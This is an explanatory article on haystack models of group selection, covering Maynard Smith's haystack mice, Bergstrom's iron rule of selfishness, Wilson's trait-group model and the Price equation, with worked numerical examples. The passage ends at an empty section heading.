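# Haystack models of group selection: how the timing of dispersal sustains or destroys cooperation

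## What is a haystack model, and what problem does it address?

A haystack model is a mathematical model of evolution in a population whose members live in temporary groups. A few individuals found each group, their descendants reproduce there for some generations, and then all the groups break up at once and their members mix in one common pool. Founders drawn at random from that pool start the next groups. The British biologist John Maynard Smith published the first model of this kind in *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (1964), using an imaginary species of mouse that lives only in haystacks. Biologists and economists still use this life cycle to work out when a trait that helps the group but harms the individual carrying it can spread.

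### Costly help and the good of the group

When a vervet monkey sees a predator, it gives an alarm call that warns other monkeys but draws the predator's attention to itself. A monkey that stays silent hears others' warnings without taking that risk, so silent monkeys should leave more offspring than callers, and calling should die out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* uses this example to illustrate the general puzzle of how altruism evolves. Biologists call a behaviour altruistic if it lowers the actor's expected number of offspring and raises that of others. The definition does not depend on intentions, so it covers insects as well as monkeys.

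In 1871, Charles Darwin suggested that a tribe whose members readily helped one another and sacrificed themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. But he also saw that the men most willing to give up their lives would often leave no children to inherit their character. He did not calculate which effect would be stronger. Many mid-twentieth-century ecologists and students of animal behaviour took for granted that natural selection produces whatever is good for the group or the species.

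In 1962 Vero Wynne-Edwards, a zoologist at the University of Aberdeen, turned that assumption into an explicit theory. His book *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* claimed that animals keep their numbers near the best level for their habitat. He argued that social displays reveal how crowded a population is, and that its members breed less when it is crowded. In his theory, populations that overbreed exhaust their food and disappear, leaving the restrained ones. Wynne-Edwards knew that an unrestrained breeder might do better than its neighbours. David Sloan Wilson, a biologist who defends group selection, recounts in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* that Wynne-Edwards nevertheless thought selection between groups easily overcame selection within them.

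The book persuaded many readers. In a 1997 interview (Web of Stories, *The first idea of population regulation by group selection*), Maynard Smith recalled that his friends and colleagues "swallowed it whole", apart from the population geneticists and a few others such as David Lack at Oxford. Critics raised two main objections, the first of which concerned the evidence. The American biologist George Williams argued in 1966 that the behaviour in question could serve the individual just as well, since an animal might leave more descendants in the long run by having fewer young in a crowded year, and a territory that looks too large in a normal year might save its owner in a bad one. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) add in *Social semantics* that field studies by Lack and others found animals breeding at the rate that maximised their own lifetime reproductive success.

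The mechanism was also in dispute. Even a group made up entirely of altruists is open to what Richard Dawkins later called "subversion from within". A single selfish mutant receives help from the others without giving any, so it leaves more offspring than they do. Individuals also reproduce much faster than groups replace one another, so the mutant's descendants have time to take over. Maynard Smith built his model to test whether selection between groups could ever overcome this process, and he concluded that it could only under narrow conditions. The debate continues. *Simulation of group selection models* reports new computer simulations, including a haystack model, in which altruism again prevails only under very restrictive conditions. According to the study, eusocial insects, some parasites and a few other species meet those conditions, but most group-living animals probably do not.

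### The public goods game

Modellers usually represent costly help with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by withholding help, although all would do better if everyone helped than if no one did. *Group Selection and the Evolution of Altruism* (Cooper and Wallace, 2001) uses a two-player version in which helping has a cost c to the helper and gives its partner a benefit b, with b greater than c. Two helpers get b − c each, and two non-helpers get nothing. When a non-helper meets a helper, the non-helper gets b and the helper loses c. A player is therefore better off by c if it withholds help, whatever its partner does.

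The many-player form is the linear public goods game, which the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane introduced to biologists in 1932. In a group of n members, each cooperator gives up c to produce a benefit b that all members, including the cooperator, share equally, so each receives b/n. A defector gives up nothing and produces nothing, but still receives its share of what others produce. If a fraction x of the group cooperates, the nx cooperators each add b/n to every member's payoff, for a total of bx. A defector's payoff is therefore bx and a cooperator's is bx − c. These payoffs represent reproduction relative to a baseline.

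Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, gives the two conditions that make this game a prisoner's dilemma. Players must do better when all cooperate than when all defect, which requires b > c. Each player must also gain by defecting, whatever the others do, which requires b/n < c, because a cooperator that switches to defecting saves c and loses only b/n, its own share of the benefit it produced. In a group of five with b = 3 and c = 1, each player gets 2 if all cooperate. If one defects, it gets 2.4 and the other four get 1.4 each. If all five defect, they get nothing.

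Now suppose that the whole population forms a single well-mixed group and that payoffs translate into rates of reproduction. Everyone receives bx, so the benefit cancels out of the comparison between the two types, and cooperators always grow more slowly than defectors by the amount c. In continuous time the fraction of cooperators obeys the equation

dx/dt = −c x(1 − x).

The right-hand side is negative whenever both types are present. The ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks exponentially at rate c, however large b is. With c = 0.1, a population that starts with 90 per cent cooperators has fewer than 6 per cent after 50 units of time. The average payoff, (b − c)x, falls as the share of cooperators falls. The population approaches the all-defect equilibrium. Bergstrom notes that the same happens under any rule that makes the type with the higher payoff reproduce faster.

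An isolated group containing both types obeys the same equation, so dividing a population into groups does not help cooperation within any one of them. Cooperation can survive only through differences between groups and what happens when the groups break up.

### The life cycle

Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012), in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*, describe the haystack cycle as an algorithm. The version below omits mutation and the features they added to study punishment.

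1. Founders leave the common pool at random and form many groups of n individuals each.
2. Each group reproduces in isolation for T generations. Offspring inherit their parent's type. Defectors leave more offspring than cooperators in the same group, and groups with more cooperators grow larger.
3. All groups break up at the same moment. This is dispersal, and in nature the exhaustion of a patch of food might trigger it.
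4. The members of all the groups mix in the common pool. A group that has grown large makes up a larger share of the pool. The modeller then scales the pool back to its original size and keeps the proportions of the two types unchanged.
5. New founders leave the pool at random, and the cycle starts again.

The founding size n controls how much groups differ at the start. Write p for the fraction of cooperators in the whole population, as distinct from x, the fraction in one group. Random founding from a large pool gives a group exactly i cooperators with the binomial probability

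C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i founders out of n. The variance of x across groups is then p(1 − p)/n, so it halves when the founding size doubles. If half the population cooperates, one group in 16 consists entirely of cooperators when n is 4, and fewer than one in a million when n is 20. Without such differences selection between groups has nothing to act on, and *The efficacy of group selection is increased by coexistence dynamics within groups* (2012) notes that theorists have often assumed for this reason that the effect needs very small groups. Most versions of the model hold n fixed, although *The concurrent evolution of cooperation and the population structures that support it* (2012) lets individuals inherit a preference for a founding size, so that n itself can evolve.

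The time in groups, T, is the number of generations between founding and dispersal, or the length of time between them in models where reproduction is continuous. When T = 1, groups break up after every generation, and the haystack model becomes D. S. Wilson's 1975 trait-group model. A larger T gives cooperative groups more time to outgrow the others, but it also gives defectors more time to displace cooperators inside each mixed group, so the effect of T is hard to guess without calculation.

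A haystack model must also specify how strongly cooperation raises a group's growth. In Cooper and Wallace's model, a group multiplies in one generation by f + (b − c)x, where f is a baseline that every individual receives. With f = 1, b = 3 and c = 1, a group with four cooperators among its five founders multiplies by 2.6, and a group with one cooperator by 1.4. Under the equal sharing described above, the fraction of cooperators in the more cooperative group falls from 80 to 74 per cent, so the group grows a little more slowly in the next generation. A mixed group's growth advantage shrinks as defectors spread through it.

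Random founding also means that the model begins without assortment, the tendency of cooperators to meet cooperators more often than defectors do. Bergstrom calls group formation nonassortative when an individual's type has no bearing on the types of the others in its group, and random founding from a large population comes very close to this. This holds only among the founders, because after several generations the members of a group descend from a handful of ancestors, and cooperators then have more cooperators around them than defectors do, on average across the population.

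### Kinds of cooperation

The outcome depends heavily on whether a cooperator benefits from its own contribution. In the public goods game above, it gets back b/n, an arrangement biologists call a whole-group benefit. A standard example is bacteria that release siderophores, molecules that scavenge iron for any nearby cell to use. With an others-only benefit, the cooperator gets nothing back, and the other n − 1 members divide all of b among themselves. Fontanari and Santos (2024) describe this version in *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model*. In a group with i cooperators, a defector then gets ib/(n − 1) above the baseline, while a cooperator gets (i − 1)b/(n − 1) − c, because only the other i − 1 cooperators help it. From here on, the benefit is whole-group unless stated otherwise.

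If b/n is greater than c, a cooperator has more offspring than it would have had by defecting, because its share of the benefit exceeds its cost. Its group mates gain even more from the act, since they receive the same b/n without bearing the cost. D. S. Wilson named this weak altruism in 1979. Strong altruism lowers the cooperator's own reproduction, either because b/n is less than c or because the benefit goes only to others. Whether altruism is weak or strong depends on the number of founders as well as on the behaviour. With b = 3 and c = 1, a lone cooperator in a pair gains 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 by cooperating, while its defecting partner gains 1.5, so the altruism is weak. In a group of five, the same act returns 0.6 at a cost of 1, which makes it strong altruism and turns the game among the five into a true prisoner's dilemma.

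Some biologists deny that weak altruism is altruism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection*, the disagreement arises because altruism can be defined by an absolute loss of fitness or by a loss relative to others. A weak altruist suffers no absolute loss but has lower fitness than every defector in its group, so an isolated mixed group loses its cooperators whether their altruism is weak or strong.

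### Dispersal and migration

Dispersal in a haystack model breaks up every group and puts all their members into one pool. In migration between lasting groups, by contrast, some individuals move from one group to another while the groups stay in place. Many authors blur this distinction by calling the common pool of a haystack model the "migrant pool".

In the models of lasting groups that Bergstrom reviews, defectors again reproduce faster than cooperators inside each group, but selfish groups are more likely to go extinct, much as Wynne-Edwards had supposed. Individuals from surviving groups then resettle the empty sites. Cooperation lasts more easily in these models when few individuals found each group, few migrate, and selfish groups die out much faster than cooperative ones. West and colleagues cite a 1976 calculation by Maynard Smith in which group selection fails once more than one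 successful migrant leaves each group. In a haystack model, selection between groups doesn't depend on extinction. The groups stay isolated until they all break up at the same time, and selection between them occurs because some send more dispersers to the pool than others.

### The balance at dispersal

Two quantities decide what a group contributes to the next cycle: its growth factor G, the number of dispersers it produces for each founder, and x_T, its fraction of cooperators after T generations. The new fraction of cooperators in the whole population is

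p′ = (average of G x_T) / (average of G),

with both averages taken over all groups. Within-group selection is the fall from x to x_T in every group that has both types. Between-group selection is the effect of unequal values of G, which give the more cooperative groups extra weight in the pool. Cooperation spreads in a given cycle if p′ is greater than p. Over many cycles the population may lose its cooperators or come to consist of nothing else. It may also be bistable, which means that both of those outcomes are stable and the starting value of p decides between them.

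Wilson rejects the conclusion that Maynard Smith drew from the haystack model, but in an essay for ProSocial World he praises the model for capturing the heart of the controversy with very few assumptions. Wynne-Edwards and his critics could each point to a real effect, but they had no common measure for comparing the two. A haystack model measures both effects in the same unit, cooperators in the pool, so researchers can calculate whether the faster growth of cooperative groups outweighs the losses of cooperators inside them before the groups break up.

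## What did Maynard Smith's 1964 model show?

Maynard Smith began with the conditions needed for the kind of selection Wynne-Edwards proposed, as quoted in *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* (2012), a blog post on the history of ecology. Groups have to be isolated from one another for a time, because animals that restrain their breeding disappear from any group that also contains unrestrained ones. One or a few animals have to found each group, since otherwise no group would consist of restrained animals alone. A group that outgrows its food supply must not move straight onto its neighbours' food, because the neighbours would then lose the advantage of their restraint.

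The haystacks meet all of these conditions. One fertilised female founds each stack, and her descendants stay there until dispersal. Each mouse is either timid (a cooperator) or aggressive (a defector). The female brings four copies of the gene that controls this behaviour, two of her own and two from her mate. Maynard Smith assumed that if any of the four was the aggressive version, it would completely replace the timid version by the time of dispersal. A stack founded with four timid copies sends out 1 + K times as many mice as any other stack, whether mixed or aggressive from the start, so K = 0.5 means 50 per cent more.

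The four gene copies can be reduced to two founders. Every stack contains a single type by the time it disperses, so each parent of a new stack carries either two timid copies or two aggressive ones. Bergstrom therefore replaces the mated female with two mice that reproduce asexually, and notes that the two models are mathematically equivalent.

### The game between two founders

Let r be the number of mice that leave a stack founded by two aggressive mice. The table shows how many descendants the founder in each row has at dispersal.

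| | Other founder timid | Other founder aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Timid founder | r(1 + K)/2 | 0 |
| Aggressive founder | r | r/2 |

Two founders of the same type share the output of their stack equally. In a mixed stack, the aggressive founder's descendants take over, so that founder gets all r and the timid founder gets none.

If a fraction p of the mice in the common pool are timid, any founder has a timid companion with probability p. A timid founder then expects pr(1 + K)/2 descendants. An aggressive founder expects pr + (1 − p)r/2, which equals r(1 + p)/2. The timid founder does better when p(1 + K) > 1 + p, and this simplifies to

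pK > 1.

If K is less than 1, timid mice can never gain, because p cannot exceed 1. The founders are then in a prisoner's dilemma, since r is greater than r(1 + K)/2. Aggression spreads from any starting point until no timid mice remain.

If K is greater than 1, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. The best reply to a timid companion is now to be timid, because half the output of a purely timid stack is more than the whole output of a mixed one. The best reply to an aggressive companion is still aggression, so the population is bistable, with the dividing line at p = 1/K.

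With K = 2, for example, the line lies at one half. A population that starts with 60 per cent timid mice reaches 95 per cent after ten cycles, while one that starts with 40 per cent falls below 2 per cent after six. However large K is, a few timid mice in an aggressive population die out, because they almost always share a stack with an aggressive founder and leave no descendants.

### Mating before dispersal

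The original model allows one way round this obstacle, which is for females to mate inside their own stack before dispersal. Taylor and Wilson (1988), in *A Mathematical Model for Altruism in Haystacks*, write m for the probability that a female does this. Otherwise she mates after dispersal with a male from the population at large. By the end of the cycle a stack holds only one type, so a timid female that mates at home is certain to have a timid partner. A timid female's overall chance of a timid partner therefore rises from p to m + (1 − m)p.

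If we put this chance into the two-founder calculation, timid mice increase when

K[m + (1 − m)p] > 1 − m.

If no females mate at home, m is zero and the condition is again pK > 1. When timid mice are very rare, p is close to zero and the condition becomes m > 1/(1 + K). If purely timid stacks are twice as productive as the others (K = 1), more than half of the females must mate at home for timidity to spread when rare. If they are only 10 per cent more productive, the threshold rises to 91 per cent.

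Taylor and Wilson similarly summarise Maynard Smith's result: when few females mate at home, selection favours the timid type only if it has a twofold advantage and is already common, and a rare timid type cannot spread unless m is close to one. By the formula above, "close to one" is right for modest advantages but too strict for large ones. With K = 4, a rare timid type spreads once m exceeds 0.2.

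### More than two founders

The calculation extends to any founding size n. A stack is now timid only if all n founders are. A timid founder has n − 1 companions, which are all timid with probability pⁿ⁻¹, and in that case it has r(1 + K)/n descendants. Otherwise it has none. In a stack with aggressive founders, those founders divide the r descendants among themselves. Averaged over all possible companions, an aggressive founder expects (r/n)(1 + p + … + pⁿ⁻¹). Timid mice therefore gain when

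K pⁿ⁻¹ > 1 + p + … + pⁿ⁻².

For n = 2 this is the earlier condition, pK > 1. An all-timid population (p = 1) can resist a rare aggressive founder if K > n − 1. An aggressive founder that joins n − 1 timid ones takes over the whole stack, whereas a timid founder in its place would have only an nth share of a larger output. The timid founder does better only if that larger output is more than n times r.

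If K = 5, purely timid stacks send out six times as many mice as the rest. With four founders per stack, timid mice then increase only if 5p³ > 1 + p + p², which means they must start above about 78 per cent of the population. The threshold is 20 per cent for two founders, 56 per cent for three and 92 per cent for five. With six founders, timid mice decline from every mixed starting point. Maynard Smith's single mated female, equivalent to two founders, is thus close to the most favourable case for timidity.

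### The iron rule of selfishness

Bergstrom derives a more general result from the prisoner's dilemma between founders, which he calls the iron rule of selfishness. It concerns a game, here called the lifetime game, in which a founder's payoff is the number of its descendants at dispersal. If founding is nonassortative and the lifetime game is a prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is a population of defectors. Bergstrom's rule gives a precise form to the biologist Alan Grafen's 1984 claim, made without proof, that there is no selection for altruism in random groups.

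The proof is short. Let q(j) be the probability that a founder's companions include exactly j cooperators. With nonassortative founding, q(j) is the same for cooperators and defectors. Let C(j) be the number of descendants of a cooperator with such companions and D(j) the number for a defector. The difference between their expected numbers of descendants is

Σ q(j)[C(j) − D(j)],

where the sum runs over every possible j. In a prisoner's dilemma a player always does better by defecting, so every term in square brackets is negative and so is the sum. The fraction of cooperators falls in every cycle. It cannot settle at a level between zero and one, because at any such level it would fall again, and it therefore approaches zero.

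This argument holds no matter how much better off a group of cooperators is than a group of defectors. As long as each founder would have more descendants by defecting, a larger benefit to the group only slows the decline of cooperation. Under this rule, cooperation can survive in a haystack model only if the lifetime game is not a prisoner's dilemma or founding is assortative. Both conditions can hold in Maynard Smith's model. The founders play a stag hunt when K is greater than 1, and timid mice share stacks more often than expected by chance when females mate at home.

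The rule does not exclude cooperation merely because defectors do better in every generation. In a mixed haystack, an aggressive mouse always outbreeds its timid neighbours, but its descendants then inherit a stack full of aggressive mice, and the lifetime game includes that later loss. Later generations also interact with relatives. *Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping* (2014) calculates that founders have zero relatedness, but their offspring in the same group do not.

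The rule also depends on how parents pass on their behaviour. Bergstrom assumes that all of a founder's descendants share its type. Fontanari and Santos studied random groups that last one generation, in which cooperators get nothing back from their own help. They required every offspring to have two different parents. In a group of two, a cooperator and a defector must therefore mate with each other, and each offspring is equally likely to inherit either type. The defector's higher payoff gives it no advantage in passing on its type, and cooperation spreads whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

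When groups are larger, the benefit of cooperation must be much larger for rare cooperators to invade. With four members and a cost equal to a tenth of an individual's baseline fitness, the benefit must be more than 29.4 times the cost. If the cost is above a fifth of baseline fitness, rare cooperators cannot invade at all. The payoffs in this model form a prisoner's dilemma, but they no longer measure how many offspring inherit each founder's behaviour. The result therefore does not refute the iron rule, although it limits how widely the rule applies among sexual animals.

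### What Maynard Smith concluded about nature

In his 1997 Web of Stories interview, Maynard Smith said that selection between groups could be effective only if the members of each group were genetically very similar and the groups differed from one another. In his model, this required a single pregnant female to found each group. He recalled an evening in Oxford when he, David Lack, Niko Tinbergen and Arthur Cain agreed that Wynne-Edwards's ideas were interesting but basically false, because real populations did not have the right group structure.

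The model gives the values of K, m and p at which timidity would spread, but this conclusion also depends on Maynard Smith's judgment of how often real animals reach them. Restraint does seem unlikely to double a group's output, and many animals live in groups with more than one founding pair. But a reader who thought large values of K were common could accept every equation and still disagree with Maynard Smith about Wynne-Edwards.

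Gregory Pollock, in a 1989 defence of Wynne-Edwards, made a different complaint, that the critics had tested an idea Wynne-Edwards never held. Wynne-Edwards had described animals that stayed near their birthplace and were spread continuously over an area, not divided into separate groups. *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* replies that Maynard Smith never attributed isolated groups to him, but argued that restraint would need them to survive cheats. The reply is persuasive on this point, because isolation favours group selection. The post also suggests that Maynard Smith tried to bias his model in favour of group selection. That is true of the isolation and the single founding female, but his assumption about mixed stacks works strongly against group selection.

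### The objection to total replacement

D. S. Wilson directs his main criticism at that assumption. In an essay for Prosocial World, he points out that a gene which always vanishes from mixed groups is "as disadvantageous as it can possibly be". Maynard Smith had fixed selection within groups at its maximum strength and found that selection between groups could rarely overcome it. Wilson proposes keeping the haystacks but letting the advantages and disadvantages of altruism determine how quickly altruists disappear. He imagines a stack founded with one altruistic gene copy and three selfish ones. After ten generations, the altruistic share might have fallen from 25 to 8 per cent, while the stack might be 40 per cent more productive than a wholly selfish one.

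Wilson says that altruism can evolve in this modified model even when it starts rare. His illustrative figures would not produce that result if all mating happened after dispersal. A rare altruistic gene nearly always enters a stack as the only copy among the four. With an output of 1.4 and a final share of 8 per cent, it leaves 1.4 × 8/25, or about 0.45, copies for each copy that a selfish gene leaves in a wholly selfish stack, so its frequency would fall by more than half in each cycle. To break even at that output, its final share would have to be at least about 18 per cent.

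The example still illustrates Wilson's point that loss can be partial, but his 1987 simulations are better evidence for the larger claim. According to Taylor and Wilson, altruism in one version became much more common once the benefit exceeded roughly 1.8 times the cost, even without mating at home. So Maynard Smith's requirement that an already common type have a twofold advantage does not hold for all haystack models.

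### Does a long time in groups justify it?

Taylor and Wilson defend total replacement as a description of the case where selection is strong and the mice spend many generations in the stack. Its accuracy depends on the product of the strength of selection, c, and the number of generations, T, because the ratio of cooperators to defectors in an isolated group shrinks by a factor of e^(−cT). If three of four founders are timid, with c = 0.1 and T = 50, timid mice make up about 2 per cent of the stack at dispersal, and total replacement is a fair approximation. With c = 0.01 and the same T, they still make up about 65 per cent. The error matters most when timid mice are rare, because nearly all of them live in mixed stacks, where Maynard Smith counts their descendants as zero.

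The assumption can also fail by chance. If the costs and benefits are extremely small and a stack stays small for many generations, random differences in who reproduces will eventually leave only one type, sometimes the timid one. Taylor and Wilson note that such drift outweighs selection only when selection is very weak. If the two types can coexist within a group, neither fully replaces the other, even when T is long.

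A very long T also creates a problem for purely timid stacks. *The efficacy of group selection is increased by coexistence dynamics within groups* gives the usual condition that groups must mix before selection within them is complete, since after that all groups would be equally productive. Maynard Smith's model does not need to meet this condition because a stack without aggressive mice stays timid indefinitely. Pollock objected that a single aggressive mutant would convert such a stack. If one birth in 10,000 produced such a mutant, a timid stack would have only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding one over 10,000 births. A mutant born shortly before dispersal would do little harm, but a longer T gives a mutant's descendants more time to take over.

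Maynard Smith also treated K as a fixed number, although it too should depend on T. In a stack with limited food, the timid mice's advantage stops growing when the food runs out, so a fixed K is reasonable. If the populations in the stacks can keep growing, the lead of a purely timid one over the others increases every generation, and K may eventually exceed n − 1 even if it began close to zero.

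## How can cooperators gain overall while losing ground in every group?

Maynard Smith's mice stay in their haystacks long enough for aggressive mice to replace timid ones in every stack that has both. But in D. S. Wilson's first model, published in 1975, groups last a single generation (T = 1), so defectors gain only a little ground in each group before everyone disperses.

Wilson's doctoral thesis, *A Theory of Group Selection* (1976), which reprints the 1975 paper, starts from the observation that most plants and animals do nearly all their travelling in a short dispersal stage. They feed, compete and avoid predators in a much smaller area. A caterpillar, for example, lives on one or a few plants, but as a butterfly it crosses whole fields. The butterflies' range sets the size of the breeding population, while a caterpillar's behaviour affects only the others on its plant. Wilson called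 the caterpillars on one plant a trait group, meaning the set of individuals within which a trait affects survival and reproduction.

Earlier theorists had mostly calculated fitness as if the trait group and the breeding population were the same. Wilson calculated it within each trait group and then averaged across groups. He found that the result depends mainly on how much the groups differ in composition. He also thought Maynard Smith had needlessly required cooperators to take over some groups completely before selection between groups can work. In Wilson's model, every group can be mixed, as long as the proportions differ between groups.

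### Two groups of a hundred

The best-known illustration appears in *Unto Others* (1998), by Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober. Wilson had already used the same numbers in *Levels of Selection* (1989), and Gildenhuys reprints and criticises them in *The Evolution of Altruism* (2003). A population of 200, half of them cooperators, divides into two groups of 100, one with 20 cooperators and the other with 80. Everyone starts with 10 offspring. Each cooperator gives up 1 and provides 5 to the other members of its group, so the benefit is others-only.

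In the first group, a cooperator receives help from 19 others and has 10 − 1 + 5 × 19/99 = 9.96 offspring. A defector receives help from all 20 cooperators and has 10 + 5 × 20/99 = 11.01. The same calculation for the second group gives the rest of the table.

| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Offspring per cooperator | 9.96 | 12.99 | 12.38 |
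| Offspring per defector | 11.01 | 14.04 | 11.62 |
| Total offspring | 1,080 | 1,320 | 2,400 |
| Cooperators after | 18.4% | 78.7% | 51.6% |

Defectors have about one more offspring than cooperators in each group, yet cooperators have more offspring on average across the whole population. This happens because 80 of the 100 cooperators live in the second group, where everyone receives a lot of help, and 80 of the 100 defectors live in the first, where help is scarce.

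If both groups had been half cooperators, the population would still have produced 2,400 offspring, but the cooperators' share would have fallen to 47.8 per cent. The costs, benefits and total amount of help are the same in both cases, so the uneven division of cooperators between the groups is what turns the loss into a gain.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* illustrates it with an imaginary drug that beats a placebo among men and among women, but does worse than the placebo when the sexes are combined. Sober and Wilson compare it to university admissions. Suppose 90 women and 10 men apply to a department that accepts 30 per cent of applicants, while 10 women and 90 men apply to one that accepts 60 per cent. Each department accepts women and men at the same rate, but together they accept 33 women and 57 men.

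### Why the groups must break up

Adding the two groups together needs a biological justification. According to Wilson's 1989 article, the total is meaningful only if members of the groups mix at dispersal or compete to found new groups.

Suppose instead that the two groups stayed apart and kept growing under the same payoffs. Because the second group would outgrow the first, the cooperators' share of the whole population would keep rising for a while, reaching about 59 per cent after eight generations. By then most individuals would belong to the second group, where defectors were still increasing, so the cooperators' share would start to fall, dropping below half by the eighteenth generation and continuing towards zero. The gain is therefore temporary unless the groups disperse and new groups start with a higher frequency of cooperators.

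Mixing can sustain cooperation only if the new groups again differ in their proportions of cooperators. If the pool of 51.6 per cent cooperators split into two groups that each had exactly that composition, cooperators would fall to 49.4 per cent in the next generation, below where they began. Sober and Wilson therefore require several groups, unequal proportions of cooperators, greater output from groups with more cooperators, and repeated mixing and regrouping. Even then, the advantage of the more cooperative groups must be large enough to outweigh cooperators' losses within groups.

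### Measuring the two effects

George Price's 1970 equation quantifies each side of this balance. Krupp (2024), in *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection*, derives it for any inherited trait. For a haystack model, the derivation can start from the earlier formula for the new frequency of cooperators, p′ = (average of G x_T)/(average of G), where G is a group's output per founder.

Let g be a group's output divided by the average output, so that g averages 1 across groups. Then p′ is the average of g x_T, and p is the average of x. Adding and subtracting the average of gx gives

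p′ − p = Cov(g, x) + average of g(x_T − x).

The covariance, Cov(g, x), is the between-group part of the change and measures how strongly a group's output rises with its initial fraction of cooperators. The other term is the within-group part, which is the average change inside groups, with more weight given to groups that send out more dispersers.

In the two-group example, g is 1,080/1,200 = 0.9 for the first group and 1.1 for the second. Each group's g differs from the average by 0.1 and its share of cooperators by 0.3, in the same direction, so the between-group part is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.030. The within-group part is the average of 0.9 × (0.184 − 0.2) and 1.1 × (0.787 − 0.8), which is −0.014. Selection between groups therefore adds 3.0 percentage points to the cooperators' overall share and selection within groups removes 1.4, for a net gain of 1.6.

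The same split gives a general rule for T = 1. Take the public goods game with a whole-group benefit, and let V be the variance of x across groups. A group's output rises by b − c for each unit of x, so the between-group part is proportional to (b − c)V. Inside a group, cooperators have c fewer offspring than defectors, and the loss is proportional to c x(1 − x). The average of x(1 − x) over all groups is p(1 − p) − V. Cooperators therefore increase when

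(b − c)V > c[p(1 − p) − V],

which simplifies to

V / [p(1 − p)] > c/b.

The left-hand side measures how unevenly the two types are distributed among groups. If all groups have the same composition, it is 0 and cooperation can never spread. If no group is mixed, it is 1 and cooperation spreads whenever b > c, that is, when cooperation benefits the group as a whole. Wilson regarded the traditional ideas of individual and group selection as the two ends of this range and expected real populations to lie between them.

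### The rule for random groups

With random founding, V is p(1 − p)/n, so the measure of unevenness is 1/n. The condition becomes 1/n > c/b, or

b/n > c.

With a whole-group benefit, cooperation therefore spreads if it is weak altruism and declines if it is strong. For an others-only benefit, the same steps give a stricter condition:

V / [p(1 − p)] > 1/n + (c/b)(n − 1)/n.

When groups are founded at random, only the first term on the right, 1/n, remains. Cooperation that benefits only others cannot spread in random groups at T = 1 if it lowers the cooperator's own fitness at all, however large b is.

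Both results follow from the fact that, in random groups, cooperators and defectors have the same companions on average and so receive the same average amount of help from others. Their average fitness therefore differs only by the effect of a cooperator's act on itself, which is b/n − c if it shares in the benefit it produces and −c if it does not. Wilson stated the rule in 1975 that, under random grouping, selection favours any trait that raises its carrier's absolute fitness, even if it raises the fitness of neighbours more.

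Suppose that individuals form pairs at random, half of them cooperate, b = 3 and c = 1, and everyone has one offspring before costs and benefits. A quarter of the pairs contain two cooperators and produce six offspring per pair, while another quarter contain two defectors and produce two per pair. In the mixed pairs, the cooperator has 1.5 offspring and the defector 2.5, so cooperators fall from 50 to 37.5 per cent there. Over all pairs, they rise from 50 to 56.25 per cent. In random groups of five with the same b and c, b/n is only 0.6, and cooperators fall from 50 to 45 per cent overall in one generation.

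A rule of this kind can hold even when payoffs are not linear. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, explain a result that Matessi and Jayakar obtained in 1976. If the last individual to join a group would get a higher payoff by cooperating, however many of the others cooperate, then cooperation takes over in randomly formed groups that last one generation. If that individual would always get a higher payoff by defecting, defection takes over, as Bergstrom's iron rule also implies.

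Their example of the first case is a tandem bicycle race. A team of two wins $20, split equally, if it finishes in time. Each rider can spend $1 on special shoes, and each pair of shoes adds 50 percentage points to the chance of winning. If only one rider buys shoes, the buyer expects a net $4 and the partner expects $5, but the buyer would have expected nothing without the shoes. If the partner has bought shoes, a rider expects $9 by buying and $5 by not buying. Buying is the better choice either way, although in a mixed team the rider who did not buy always comes out ahead. If the better choice depends on what the others do, the population may be bistable, as in Maynard Smith's stag hunt, or it may keep both types.

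### How uneven is a 20/80 split?

By this rule, cooperators in the example from *Unto Others* should not gain overall under random founding, because the benefit of cooperating goes only to others. They gain because Sober and Wilson chose the composition of the groups. The variance between the two groups is 0.09, so the measure of unevenness is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. With n = 100, b = 5 and c = 1, cooperators gain overall only if this measure is above 0.208. Groups with 27 and 73 cooperators would be just uneven enough, but groups with 28 and 72 would not.

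Random founding would produce a value of 0.01. In groups of 100 drawn from a population that is half cooperators, the number of cooperators has a standard deviation of 5, so most groups have between 40 and 60. A group with 20 or fewer is at least six standard deviations below the average and would occur less than once in a billion groups. Under random founding, the between-group part of the change would shrink from 3.0 percentage points to less than 0.1, and cooperators would fall from 50 to 47.9 per cent.

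The example therefore proves that the reversal is possible, but it gives no reason to expect it in large groups that form at random. According to Gildenhuys, Sober and Wilson think groups could come to differ through chance, kinship, or cooperators recognising one another. Their main example of kinship is a parasite that infects ants. One of the parasites in an ant enters its brain and makes the ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is more likely to eat it. The parasite in the brain dies, while the others reproduce in their new host. Because the parasites multiply asexually before they enter the ant, many of those inside one ant carry the same genes.

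Wilson described a similar effect in 1975. In his model, n females settle at random in each group and lay e eggs each, and the larvae then mix and interact. The groups of larvae are e times larger than the groups of females but vary just as much in composition, so they vary far more than random groups of larvae would. A trait that benefits only others can then spread if a larva with the trait loses less than e − 1 times what each other larva in the group gains. With ten eggs per female, it could lose almost nine times as much as each companion gained. Because the females settle at random, the extra variation comes entirely from reproduction after founding.

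He also suggested that patchy environments might create enough extra variation for strong altruism. Fontanari and Santos call this a mistake and credit Brian Charlesworth with correcting it in 1979.

The condition for cooperators to increase does not contain p, so if the measure of unevenness stayed at 0.36, cooperators would increase until no defectors remained. A stable mixture would require groups to become less uneven as cooperators spread. Gildenhuys expects a stable mixture because defectors have more help to exploit as cooperators become common, but that does not follow from these payoffs.

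### Is weak altruism altruism?

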